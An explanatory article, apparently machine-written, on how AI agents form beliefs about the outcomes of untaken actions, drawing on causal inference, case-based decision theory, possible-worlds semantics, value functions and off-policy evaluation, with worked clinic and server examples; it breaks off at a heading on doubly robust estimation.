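# How an AI system can form beliefs about the outcomes of actions it has not taken

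## What is a belief about an action that is not taken?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions, such as a program that steers a vehicle or recommends a medical treatment. To choose between two actions, it needs to predict what would follow from each. Once it has acted, it can check only the prediction about the action it took. The other prediction remains a belief about what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

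Several fields deal with such beliefs. Causal inference, a branch of statistics and computer science, is about working out the effects of actions from data. Reinforcement learning is about programs that learn to act by trial and error. Decision theory, a field in both philosophy and economics, is about what makes a choice rational. Philosophers call a sentence of the form "if A were so, C would be so" a counterfactual, even though A may be true. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), someone remarks that if Jones had swallowed arsenic, he would have exactly the symptoms he has now, which is a reason to think that he did swallow it. Similarly, any action an agent considers may turn out to be the one it takes.

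Most of what follows uses a small example from *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026). Patients at a clinic for a chronic disease receive one of two treatments, 0 or 1, and then recover or do not. Physicians have chosen the treatments so far, but a program with access to their records is about to take over.

### Three kinds of question

The program can use the records to count how often patients who received treatment 0 recovered. This is written P(y | a), the probability of outcome y among the cases in which action a occurs. This probability reflects whatever went along with the treatment, including the physicians' reasons for prescribing it.

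The question might instead be what share of patients would recover if the AI system gave them all treatment 0, whatever the physicians would have done. This question is interventional and is written P(y | do(a)), where do(a) means that something outside the system being modeled sets the action a.

Suppose a patient received treatment 1 and did not recover. Whether this patient would have recovered with treatment 0 is a hindsight counterfactual question. It is written P(y_a | a′, y′), the probability that the outcome would have been y under action a, given that the action was in fact a′ and the outcome was y′. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes this as what would have happened "in this very episode", rather than what usually happens after the action.

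Before choosing, an agent needs answers to interventional questions, such as whether braking hard will avoid an accident. Only afterwards can a driver ask whether braking prevented one. The answers to these two kinds of question can differ greatly, as Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, show with a coin-guessing example from an earlier textbook. Someone offers you $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin flip, and you guess heads and lose. Your expected winnings were the same for either guess beforehand, but given how the coin fell, guessing heads rather than tails cost you $10,000.

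Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, argued that counterfactual concepts are needed only to trace what caused the outcome in an individual case, not to study the likely effects of an intervention. On that view, an agent could choose well without asking what would have happened had it acted differently. Such hindsight is still useful for learning from a failure. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives the example of a boat that picks a heading while a hidden current pushes it off course. To tell a bad decision from bad luck, one has to know where another heading would have taken the boat in that same current.

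The line between before and after acting is not perfectly clean, because an agent may notice which way it is leaning before it acts, and that leaning can be evidence. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) discusses Bareinboim's example of a gambler whose choices depend on how drunk he is, so noticing that he is about to place a risky bet should make him reconsider. He can ask how the other option would turn out for someone inclined as he is, which has the form of a hindsight question even though he has not yet acted. According to the paper, this case should rarely arise for a computer program, because the program's interface defines its possible inputs and a learner with access to the program can see what its choices depend on.

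### Structural causal models

To say what would follow from an action, we have to decide which facts to keep. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this problem in 1947. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" seems true of a dry match in ordinary air, but only if we assume that the match would still be dry and oxygen still present, and do not assume that the room would still be dark. Goodman found no way to state which facts to keep without relying on other counterfactuals.

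A structural causal model settles the matter by stipulation. It is a set of equations, one per variable, each of which fixes that variable from its causes and a noise term. The noise term stands for everything outside the model that affects the variable, and the model includes a probability distribution over the noise terms. For the clinic there are two equations:

A ← 1 if U < 0.8, otherwise 0

Y ← 1 if U < 0.4 − 0.2 × A, otherwise 0

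Here A is the treatment, Y is 1 for recovery, and U is the patient's age, rescaled so that it is spread evenly between 0 and 1. (The original allows any value between 0 and 0.4 in place of 0.2.) The first equation describes the physicians' habit of giving treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. The second describes the biology. Patients below a certain age recover, and that age is lower under treatment 1. U serves as the noise term, because nothing in the model explains it and privacy rules hide it from the program. It is also a confounder, meaning that it influences both the choice of action and the outcome.

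An action replaces one equation. For example, do(A = 0) replaces the physicians' rule with A ← 0 and leaves the recovery equation and the spread of ages unchanged. The 40% of patients with U below 0.4 then recover. With A ← 1, only 20% recover, so treatment 0 is better.

In the records, however, treatment 1 looks better. Everyone who received treatment 0 has U of at least 0.8, and none of them recovered. Everyone who received treatment 1 has U below 0.8, and the 25% of them with U below 0.2 recovered. A program that ranked the treatments by P(y | a) would therefore prefer treatment 1, and the recovery rate would be half what it would have been with treatment 0.

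For the patient who received treatment 1 and did not recover, U must be between 0.2 and 0.8. With the same U but treatment 0, the patient would have recovered if U was below 0.4, which covers a third of that range. So the probability of recovery with treatment 0 is zero, 40% or 33%, depending on which of the three questions the program is answering.

Most models have more variables and a separate noise term for each. Wang and colleagues use a job-training programme, with L for a person's education and motivation, A for enrolment and Y for later employment:

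L = f_L(ε_L)

A = f_A(L, ε_A)

Y = f_Y(L, A, ε_Y)

Setting enrolment from outside replaces the second line with A = a. The assumption that every other line stays the same is called autonomy, and it can fail. For example, giving a patient a drug may change how the patient behaves or how the clinic measures the outcome, and then the equation for Y changes too.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which asking what would have happened to patients under the other choice changes how we judge their physicians' decisions. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug helps the resistant patients and harms the rest. Physicians mostly prescribe it to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that in this model only resistant patients have. In the records, 74% of those who took the drug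 survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. If everyone took it, 25% would survive, and if no one did, 40% would. Yet among the untreated patients, only about 2% of those who died would have survived with the drug, and about nine in ten of those who survived would have died with it. The physicians were therefore giving the drug to the right patients, even though giving it to everyone would do harm overall.

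### Potential outcomes and the fundamental problem

Statisticians often express the same ideas without writing equations for the mechanism. Each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(0) under treatment 0 and Y(1) under treatment 1. In a structural model, Y(0) and Y(1) are the outcomes the equations give for that patient's own noise term when A ← 0 or A ← 1 replaces the physicians' rule. Both outcomes are potential until a treatment is chosen. Then the outcome under the chosen treatment is factual and the other is counterfactual.

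Four patients from the clinic model show what the records leave out.

| Patient's U | Treatment received | Y(0) | Y(1) | Outcome in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | recovers | recovers | recovers |
| 0.3 | 1 | recovers | does not | does not |
| 0.6 | 1 | does not | does not | does not |
| 0.9 | 0 | does not | does not | does not |

The patients at 0.3 and 0.6 have identical records, which show that each received treatment 1 and did not recover. Treatment 0 would have cured one of them and had no effect on the other.

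We cannot observe both potential outcomes for the same unit, so we cannot observe the effect of a treatment on that unit. In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. For example, a fourth-grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic course cannot also have spent that year on the old one.

The average effect over a population is easier to estimate than the effect on one person. The average of Y(1) − Y(0) equals the average of Y(1) minus the average of Y(0), and these two averages can be estimated from different people. If the clinic assigned treatments at random, the program could estimate both and would find the difference of minus 20 percentage points. This still relies on the assumption that the outcome observed in a patient under a treatment is that patient's potential outcome for it, so that "treatment 1" means one definite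 thing. The assumption fails for a supposed action such as "being obese", because people can become obese, or stop being obese, in many ways that affect the heart differently.

Experiments usually cannot answer hindsight questions about individuals, because nobody can revive a patient who died untreated and then treat them. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026), however, gives conditions under which physical operations can produce samples of counterfactual quantities, for instance when an experimenter can separately control what each later mechanism receives as the action's value.

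### The vocabulary of learning agents

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each situation. The first equation of the clinic model is the physicians' policy. When the program takes over, it replaces that equation with its own rule. The simplest such rule is do(A = 0), which gives everyone the same treatment. A state is a description of the situation. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) characterises it as a summary of the information necessary for predicting the future. In the clinic, the state would be the patient's condition at each visit, including age, and the program sees only part of it. The reward is the number that the agent tries to maximise, here 1 for a recovery and 0 otherwise.

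A Bayesian agent holds degrees of belief and revises them by the rules of probability. Its prior is its degree of belief before taking a piece of evidence into account, and its posterior is its degree of belief afterwards. Suppose the program gives even odds to two hypotheses: that treatment 1 would cure 20% of all patients, or that it would cure 40%. It gives the treatment to a patient picked at random, and the patient recovers. A recovery was twice as likely under the 40% hypothesis, so the posterior is two thirds for 40% and one third for 20%. The recovery tells the program nothing about treatment 0 unless its hypotheses already link the two treatments.

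### Why every answer needs an assumption

Some tie of that kind is unavoidable. Suppose the clinic's recovery equation were really this one:

Y ← 1 if U < 0.2, otherwise 0

In the changed model, the treatment makes no difference to anyone. The physicians' patients would still have had the same outcomes, so the records would be identical. But giving everyone treatment 0 would cure 20% of patients, compared with 40% in the original model. Researchers call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine its value. The effect of treatment 0 is not identifiable from the physicians' records alone, but it becomes identifiable if the program can assign treatments at random.

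The clinic example is not unusual. Bareinboim and colleagues proved in their 2021 chapter that almost every structural causal model has another that matches it on everything one could observe passively but differs on the effects of actions. Similarly, almost every model has another that matches it in all experiments but differs on what would have happened in a past case if a different action had been taken. Here "almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. More data of the same kind cannot determine which model is correct, and neither can more computation, so anyone who wants an answer has to add an assumption that links the cases they have seen to the one they have not.

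People constantly form beliefs about actions they did not take, often without noticing. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the room light up feels that they have seen what happens both with and without the flick. Holland observed that they have only assumed the room would otherwise have stayed dark, and that this assumption would be less plausible if the light had been going on and off by itself all evening. He called assuming that a thing stays the same between two times the scientific solution to the fundamental problem. The statistical solution is to compare different units and rely on how the treatments were assigned. The two solutions depend on different assumptions, usually untestable, so one can fail where the other holds. The same is true of the methods an agent uses to predict the results of actions it has not taken.

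## How do general rules and similar cases bear on an untried action?

People answer many questions about untried actions without running an experiment. Someone who has never put a hand in a fire knows the fire would burn them, either from the general rule that fire burns skin or because other people have been burned that way. An AI system can also reason from general rules and similar cases. Both supply the kind of assumption that every such answer needs, one that links the untried action's result to results already observed.

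### Hypotheses that cover two histories

*The Predictive Role of Counterfactuals* (Di Tillio, Gilboa and Samuelson, 2011) combines rules and similar cases in a single model. The model builds on a broader account of learning from experience, later published as *Dynamics of inductive inference in a unified framework* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013).

In each period, the agent observes some circumstances, which can include its own action, and then an outcome. A complete history lists the circumstances and outcomes of every period. A hypothesis is any set of complete histories. For example, the rule "objects put in fire burn" is the set of all histories in which every object put in fire burns. An analogy between two cases is the set of histories in which the two turn out alike. Before observing anything, the agent gives each hypothesis A a nonnegative weight φ(A).

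To predict the next outcome, the agent drops every hypothesis that conflicts with what it has observed. For each possible outcome, it then adds up the weights of the remaining hypotheses that imply that outcome. The agent considers outcomes with larger totals more likely.

Now suppose that history h has happened and the agent wonders about an alternative, h′, that conflicts with it. A hypothesis adds its weight to the belief that h′ would have led to outcome y if it meets these conditions:

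- At least one history in the hypothesis matches h.
- At least one history in it matches h′.
- Every history in it that matches h′ contains the outcome y.

One hypothesis can contain some histories that match h and others that match h′, even though no single history can match both. Events that happened can then refute the hypothesis and so change the belief about events that didn't happen.

Di Tillio and colleagues give the example of John, who studies for an exam instead of going to a party. Suppose an observer gives weight 3 to the rule "anyone would pass", weight 5 to "those who study will pass and the rest will fail" and weight 2 to "no one will pass". John's choice to study refutes none of these rules, so the observer gives weight 3 to the prediction that he would have passed if he had gone to the party and weight 7 to the prediction that he would have failed. If John then fails the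 exam, only "no one will pass" remains, and the observer becomes certain that he would also have failed if he had gone to the party.

The paper tests the model on three questions of increasing difficulty. The first is what would have happened if someone had put her hand in the fire. All the evidence indicates that she would have been burned. The general rule that fire burns has survived every test, and every past case of a hand in a fire is an analogy that supports the same conclusion.

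General rules can support conflicting predictions about what would have happened if the US government had rescued the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008. One rule is that confidence returns when the government bails out all large financial institutions. Another is that a crisis begins after the government has bailed out a small number of them. Both rules apply to the actual history as well as the alternative. Analogies with earlier rescues also support conflicting predictions. The resulting belief depends on how much weight each rule and analogy gets, and later events can change it by refuting some of the rules.

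Anyone can make up rules about what would have happened without gravity, for instance that only light atoms would have existed. Every such rule fits the observations, because gravity has always held and so no observation has tested the rule. There are no similar cases either. Di Tillio and colleagues conclude that it would be reasonable for the weights to be equal for all outcomes, or all zero.

That conclusion comes from their choice of starting weights, not from how the model works. An untested rule keeps its full weight, as a well-tested one does, and testing helps a rule only by eliminating its competitors. An agent whose starting weights favoured one rule about a world without gravity would therefore be confident about that rule with no evidence. The same can happen with an action unlike any the agent has seen.

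The model also shows how a rule can survive in part when someone breaks it. In a game where players move in turn, backward induction means working out the best final move, then the best move before it, and so on back to the start. Suppose the hypotheses are that all players follow backward induction for the last move, for the last two moves, and so on. If a player departs from it with five moves to go, this refutes the hypotheses that cover five or more moves. The remaining hypotheses imply that everyone will follow it from the next move onward, so a player can use them to predict the result of a move that nobody expects.

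### When a Bayesian has no answer

Di Tillio and colleagues define a Bayesian agent as one that puts weight only on hypotheses containing a single complete history. Such an agent has no counterfactual beliefs. Once Lehman Brothers has failed, for example, the agent rules out every history that contains a rescue, so none of its remaining hypotheses describes what would have happened if the bank had been rescued.

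A Bayesian agent can still choose. Before it acts, histories with either action are possible, so it can calculate the probability of each outcome given each action, P(y | a). In the clinic, however, these probabilities make the worse treatment look better.

The result also depends on what a history includes. Suppose each state lists both of a patient's potential outcomes as well as the treatment received. If the prior matches the clinic model, the Bayesian can then calculate the probability that treatment 0 would have cured a patient who received treatment 1 and did not recover. This probability is one third, as in the structural model, and the Bayesian still puts all the weight on single states.

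The Bayesian has no answer about an untried action because its description of the world leaves out what that action would have yielded. Adding this information gives the Bayesian an answer, but that answer depends on the prior, and a Bayesian with a different prior could fit the records equally well.

### Can counterfactual conclusions improve predictions?

An agent that is sure what an untaken action would have led to might add that outcome to its data, as if it had observed it, and then make further predictions from the enlarged data. Di Tillio and colleagues proved that a logically omniscient agent gains nothing by doing this. Such an agent has considered every hypothesis in advance and sees everything each one implies.

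The agent may add a conclusion only if the conclusion is certain, meaning that it is implied by every hypothesis that has positive weight, fits the actual history and covers the alternative. Adding it can newly eliminate only hypotheses that fit the actual history but allow some other outcome in the alternative, and these already have zero weight, so all the totals stay the same. For example, after John fails, the observer can add that he would have failed after the party. The only hypothesis with any weight that this contradicts is "anyone would pass", which his actual failure has already eliminated.

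The authors compare this to a theorem in logic that anything provable using an intermediate result can also be proved without it. They expect the same to hold for uncertain conclusions if the agent averages over the possible outcomes using its own probabilities. Similarly, when a learning program fills in its records with its own predictions about untaken actions, the records become longer but gain no new evidence.

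According to Di Tillio and colleagues, some beliefs people have about what might have been are left over from making decisions. Before choosing, an agent has to predict the results of each option, and it may remember those predictions afterwards even though they have no further use.

Other counterfactual beliefs rest on an assumption that the agent's original model did not contain. Statisticians add such an assumption when they fill in missing values by averaging over similar records. The added assumption can improve predictions when data are scarce, but it can also make them worse. People may sometimes decide what would have happened in history by asking which answer suits their political opinions.

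The most important reason is that no real reasoner is logically omniscient, so none can list and weigh every hypothesis in advance. Working out what a rescue of Lehman Brothers would have led to may suggest a new regularity, or show that a trusted rule has an implausible consequence. Any program that has not yet worked out all the implications of what it knows can benefit in this way from thinking further about the same evidence.

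### Estimating from similar cases

Suppose a machine has a dial, and someone has tried settings 4, 5 and 9, with outcomes 10, 12 and 14. The simplest way to predict the outcome at setting 6 is to copy the outcome at the nearest setting tried. This is the nearest-neighbour method, and it gives 12, the outcome at setting 5. Averaging the outcomes at the two nearest settings, 4 and 5, gives 11.

Kernel estimation uses all the cases but gives more weight to similar ones:

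prediction = (sum of similarity × outcome) ÷ (sum of similarities)

If similarity is 1 divided by the distance between settings, the three cases have weights 1/2, 1 and 1/3. The weighted outcomes add up to 21.67 and the weights to 1.83, so the prediction is about 11.8.

None of these figures is guaranteed. To get a guarantee, we could assume that the outcome changes by at most 3 for each unit on the dial. Setting 5 gave 12, so the outcome at setting 6 would have to lie between 9 and 15. The other two cases allow wider ranges, so they don't narrow this one. The data can refute such an assumption but can't confirm it. The rise from 10 to 12 between settings 4 and 5 rules out any limit below 2, but the outcome might still jump somewhere between the settings tried.

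The same calculations for setting 20, along with a straight line fitted by least squares, give this:

| Method | Setting 6 | Setting 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 12 | 14 |
| Inverse-distance average | 11.8 | 12.3 |
| Straight line | 12 | 22 |
| Change of at most 3 per unit | 9 to 15 | −19 to 47 |

At setting 6 the methods nearly agree. At setting 20 they differ by almost 10, and the guaranteed range is 66 wide. The average doesn't reflect this uncertainty, and the figure of 12.3 looks just as precise as 11.8. Dividing by the sum of the similarities always keeps the average between 10 and 14, however far away the setting is.

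Matching applies the same idea to potential outcomes. It estimates what would have happened to a patient under the other treatment from the outcomes of similar patients who received it. Suppose the clinic lifted its privacy rules and let the program see each patient's age. For the patient with U = 0.3, who received treatment 1 and did not recover, the program would look for someone of about that age who received treatment 0. It would find no one, because the physicians gave treatment 0 only to patients with U of at least 0.8. None of those patients recovered, so the program would predict from the nearest match that treatment 0 would have failed, although it would have worked. Matching would suggest that treatment 0 cures nobody, when it would cure 40% of all patients.

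### Choosing directly from remembered cases

In *Case-Based Decision Theory*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995) proposed a rule for choosing an action that starts from remembered cases. Each case consists of a past problem q, the action taken and its result r. When a new problem p arises, each action a receives the score

U(a) = sum of s(p, q) × u(r), over the cases in which the agent took a

Here s is the similarity between the problems, and u measures how far the result was above or below an aspiration level, the result that would leave the agent neither pleased nor disappointed. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions* recommends this approach when it is hard to list the possible states of the world or the result of each action in each state.

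An action the agent has never tried has no past cases, so it scores zero. The agent will try something new only if nothing it has tried scores above zero. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997), in *Act similarity in case-based decision theory*, found this implausible. Under this rule, someone looking for a house would be no more likely to buy one in a neighbourhood where she had lived happily than one in a neighbourhood she did not know, since she has never bought either house. When an action involves a number, such as an asking price, almost every exact price is untried and so scores zero.

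They therefore extended similarity to pairs of problems and actions:

U(a) = sum of s((p, a), (q, b)) × u(r), over all remembered cases

A past action b can count for or against an untried action a. The comparison has to be between pairs, each made up of an action and its circumstances, because two actions may be alike only when their circumstances differ. Driving on the left in New York, for instance, is like driving on the right in London, since both go against traffic.

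In the dial example, with an aspiration level of 11 and inverse-distance similarity, the three results are worth −1, 1 and 3. Setting 6 scores 1.5 and setting 20 scores about 0.3, whereas both would score zero under the original rule. Because the formula is a sum and not an average, the score approaches zero as the cases become less similar, which suits an agent with little relevant evidence. But the score also grows as similar successes accumulate, even if each was no better than the last, so it is not a prediction of the outcome.

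### Who decides what counts as similar?

All of these methods need a measure of similarity, and the choice of measure can determine the answer. One way to infer a person's measure is from their choices. Gilboa and Schmeidler imagine asking someone to rank the available actions under every conceivable pattern of past results. They prove that if these rankings are consistent in certain ways, they fix the person's similarity function almost uniquely. The main requirement is that if the person prefers one action to another given either of two sets of results, they also prefer it given both sets combined. The resulting function describes what the person treats as similar, and the person could be wrong about that similarity.

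Another way is to learn the measure from data. Argenziano and Gilboa (2019), in *Second-Order Induction in Prediction Problems*, studied a similarity function with a separate weight w for each attribute of a case:

s(x, x′) = exp(−sum of w × (difference in that attribute)²)

An attribute with zero weight has no effect, while one with a large weight makes two cases dissimilar even if they differ on it only slightly. To choose the weights, one predicts each case's outcome from the other cases and finds the weights that minimize the errors plus a small penalty for each attribute used.

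Leaving out cases can also help to choose between methods. On the dial, the nearest-neighbour method misses each of the three outcomes by 2, for a mean squared error of 4. The inverse-distance average misses them by about 2.3, 1.2 and 2.9, for a mean squared error of about 5.1. The nearest-neighbour method does better on this test, but three cases are far too few to settle which method is better.

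Argenziano and Gilboa proved that if the outcome depends continuously on a fixed set of attributes, then with enough observations the best-fitting similarity measures almost certainly use exactly the attributes that matter and give nearly the same predictions. With many attributes and few observations, different sets of attributes are likely to fit about equally well, and finding the best measure becomes computationally hard. They contrast boiling water with revolutions. Anyone can boil more water, and few factors matter besides temperature and pressure. Revolutions are rare, and historians can always propose another factor, so two experts with the same facts can reasonably disagree about whether a revolution would have succeeded if someone had attempted it.

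The favourable result assumes that observations cover the whole range of attributes. If an action is one of those attributes, the data must keep including examples from every region of possible actions. Leaving out tried cases tests how well a measure predicts tried actions, but it cannot show that the measure still works at the untried setting 20.

### The closest possible worlds

In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis used similarity in another way, to explain when "if A were so, C would be so" is true. On their theory, it is true when C holds in all the closest possible worlds where A holds. A possible world is a complete way things might have been, and it is closer the more similar it is to the actual world. This explains how adding a detail can reverse a conclusion. Goodman's match would have lit if struck, but not if struck in a room without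 oxygen. The closest worlds in which someone strikes it contain oxygen, and those without oxygen are further away.

A similar case is different from a close possible world. The case most similar to using setting 6 today may be a recorded trial of setting 5 last week. The closest world in which the dial is at 6 has the same machine on the same day, with almost everything else unchanged. That world is a much better comparison, but nobody can observe what happens there. The possible-worlds theory is about what makes a counterfactual true, so an agent still needs laws, a causal model or actual cases to find out whether one is true.

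The main objection is that it is unclear which similarities count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Quine's example of Julius Caesar in command during the Korean War. He would have used the atom bomb if we keep his ruthlessness the same, or catapults if we keep his knowledge of weapons the same.

Lewis first proposed relying on our ordinary sense of overall similarity. Kit Fine objected in 1975 with a counterexample. Suppose President Nixon had a button that would launch nuclear missiles but never pressed it. It seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world in which he presses it and a short circuit prevents the launch is much more like ours than a world devastated by war is. Lewis's proposal therefore implies, wrongly, that there would have been no war.

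Lewis replied in 1979 by ranking the criteria for similarity between worlds. The most important is avoiding large, widespread violations of the laws of nature. The second is keeping particular facts exactly the same over as much of space and time as possible, and the third is avoiding small, local violations. Approximate similarity in particular facts matters little or not at all. The short circuit would require an extra small violation and gain only approximate similarity, so the world with the war is closer to the actual world.

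This ranking has trouble with a simple bet. If you decline to bet on heads and the coin lands heads, it seems true that you would have won had you bet, but only if we hold fixed the particular fact of how the coin landed. Lewis admitted that he did not know what to make of such cases. In 2010, Michael Morreau used a theorem about voting to argue that there may be no satisfactory way to combine many respects of similarity into a single ranking.

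A structural causal model gives the expected answers to both examples without ranking worlds by similarity. If Nixon presses the button, the equations downstream of the button produce a launch. The equation for the coin does not include the bet, so betting does not change how the coin lands. But someone had to decide which variables appear in which equations, and that decision determines what an action changes, which the similarity ranking was meant to determine.

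### Value functions

Reinforcement learning programs usually do not compare stored cases one by one. Many of them learn a value function, Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then always chooses the action with the highest value. The values for the best possible policy satisfy

Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (average over next states s′ of the highest Q\*(s′, a′))

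R is the immediate reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When an agent compares these values and takes the best action, the other values are its beliefs about the actions it is not taking.

If the program keeps its values in a table, the entry for an untried action stays at its starting value, much like the zero in case-based decision theory. A neural network instead calculates all the values from shared parameters, so learning from one action also changes the values of other actions, including those in other states. The straight line fitted to the dial is a small example, in which two numbers learned from three settings give a value to every setting. In a network, training determines which situations and actions affect one another, without a measure of similarity written by hand.

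*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) examined an agent trained to play Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent had learned a value for each state, not for each action. The researchers changed only one or two things in a state and checked whether its value changed as the rules of the game would suggest. For example, a player needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. In 95.61% of tests, the state with both the diamond and the pickaxe had a higher value than the states with only one or neither. A random ranking would put that state first a quarter of the time. A state with a ripe plant, which the agent can eat, had a higher value than one with an unripe plant in 99.31% of tests.

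The agent's value function had also learned to treat a full inventory as a sign that little reward is left, because the game rewards each achievement only once and the agent has no memory of what it has done. When Naderi and colleagues swapped the inventories of early and late scenes, the late inventory lowered the estimated value of both scenes in 89.1% of pairs. Judging the remaining reward by the inventory is reasonable in ordinary play, but it would mislead an agent that had been given its tools, because that agent could still earn the rewards for making them.

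In these tests, the researchers compared the values with rankings they had drawn up from the rules. They did not play on from the edited states to measure the reward that followed. Because the values are for states, an agent could use them to compare actions only if it could also predict which state each action would lead to.

Korkmaz (2026), in *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents' action values directly by making the agents take actions they would normally reject. In a random fraction of states, each agent had to take its second-ranked action in some runs and its last-ranked action in others. If the values are accurate, taking the second-ranked action should reduce performance only slightly, and taking the last-ranked one should reduce it more.

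Korkmaz compared ordinary training with adversarially robust training, which is meant to stop tiny changes in an agent's input, such as slightly altered pixels, from changing the action it chooses. Robust training adds a penalty if such a change could make the agent rank another action highest. The table shows the average drop in score in three Atari games over all the fractions tested, where 0 means no drop and 1 means a drop to the game's minimum score.

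| Game | Training | Second-ranked action | Last-ranked action |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | Standard | 0.191 | 0.398 |
| BankHeist | Robust | 0.449 | 0.311 |
| RoadRunner | Standard | 0.247 | 0.393 |
| RoadRunner | Robust | 0.414 | 0.345 |
| Freeway | Standard | 0.302 | 0.311 |
| Freeway | Robust | 0.351 | 0.241 |

In all three games, the robustly trained agents lost more by taking the action they ranked second-best than by taking the one they ranked worst. The standard agents ranked the two correctly, though in Freeway the difference is too small to mean much. Korkmaz's *Supplementary Material of How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* reports that another robust training method, RADIAL, also produced less accurate values than standard training.

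The supplement contains a proof that the penalty can cause this. Suppose the true values of three actions in some state are 1, 0.20 and 0.17. The penalty shrinks if the estimate for the best action rises and the estimate for the second-best falls. The third action is the best one in another state, so training raises its estimate there, and because the states share parameters, its estimate rises here too. With changes of 10%, the estimates become 1.10, 0.18 and 0.187. The top action is still correct, but the other two are now in the wrong order.

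The experiment is a harsher test than the definition of Q requires, because these agents had to depart from the best action many times in the same game, whereas Q(s, a) covers departing from it once and then returning to it. Some of the losses may reflect how well an agent recovers from repeated mistakes, though that would not easily explain why the last-ranked action lowered scores less than the second-ranked one in every game. When the robustly trained agents could take their top-ranked action, they scored about as well as the standard ones, so their ordinary scores would not have revealed the problem. It would appear only when something blocked the preferred action and the agent had to take its second choice.

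## When do records of past actions show what another action would do?

Many programs that choose actions start from records of choices that other people or programs made. Suppose a company wants software to decide when to restart a server. Human operators have decided so far, and their records list the load on the server, whether they restarted it, and whether it then failed. Here are 1,000 cases:

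| Load | Action | Cases | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Restart | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| High | No restart | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Low | Restart | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Low | No restart | 400 | 80 | 20% |

At either load, the server failed less often after a restart. But over all cases, it failed 34% of the time after a restart (170 of 500) and only 28% of the time without one (140 of 500). This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox, and it happens here because load is a confounder. Operators mostly restart the server when the load is high, and high load makes failure more likely whether or not they restart it.

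### Adjusting for the load

The overall failure rate after an action is an average of the rates at each load x:

P(y | a) = sum over x of P(x | a) × P(y | a, x)

For restarts this is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%. The weights are 0.8 and 0.2 because the operators did 80% of their restarts at high load.

If the software restarted the server in every case, the load would still be high half the time. Replacing the operators' rule changes neither how often the load is high nor how the server responds to a restart at a given load. So P(x) takes the place of P(x | a):

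P(y | do(a)) = sum over x of P(x) × P(y | a, x)

This is the adjustment formula. Always restarting gives 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%, and never restarting gives 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%. Software that compared the raw rates would choose never to restart, which is worse by 15 percentage points.

The formula is right only if x includes every confounder and excludes consequences of the action. For example, if restarts prevent failures by freeing memory, comparing only cases with the same amount of free memory afterwards would hide the benefit.

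### Importance weighting

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how well a new policy would do from records made under an old one. One method, importance weighting, counts a case more heavily if the new policy would take the recorded action more often than the old policy did. Let π₀(a | x) be the probability that the old policy takes action a in situation x, and π(a | x) the probability under the new policy. Then

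weight = π(a | x) ÷ π₀(a | x)

estimate = (sum of weight × outcome) ÷ (number of cases)

The estimate for always restarting gives each high-load restart a weight of 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, each low-load restart a weight of 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5, and each case without a restart a weight of zero. The weighted failures add up to 160 × 1.25 + 10 × 5 = 250 out of 1,000 cases, or 25%, the same as before.

The estimate becomes unstable when the old policy rarely took an action that the new one would take. If the operators had restarted the server in only 1% of low-load cases, there would be five such restarts, each with a weight of 100. The estimate would be 20% if none of the five led to a failure, 30% if one did, and 40% if two did.

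A common measure of this problem is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It is 320 for the policy "always restart", and would fall to about 20 if the chance of a restart at low load were 1%. It is 800 for the policy "restart only at high load", which is closer to what the operators already do.

*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) measured how much this closeness matters. The new policies treated a fixed share of people with the highest estimated benefit. When the old policy used the same estimates as the new one, the median effective sample was 56% of the records, and importance weighting was off by more than 10% in about 8% of test settings. When the old policy used unrelated scores, the median effective sample fell to 19%, and errors this large occurred in 32% of settings.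 But a user normally has only one set of records, and among policies evaluated on the same records, effective sample size poorly predicted which estimates were wrong.

If a policy makes several decisions in a row, their weights multiply, so ten successive low-load restarts would have a combined weight of nearly ten million. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports an effective sample size of 1 out of 500 patients for one learned treatment policy, because almost all the weight was on a single patient.

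Two common ways to steady the estimate are to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases, and to cap the largest weights. Yeom, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Determinism*, tried both in simulated advertising auctions, where six new bidding strategies raised the rate of clicks by 35% to 42%. The typical error in the estimated gain was about 356 percentage points with plain weights, 20 after dividing by their sum, and 5 after capping as well. But capping introduces its own error. In the server example, capping the weights at 2 would lower the plain estimate from 25% to 22%, however many cases there were.

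### Doubly robust estimation

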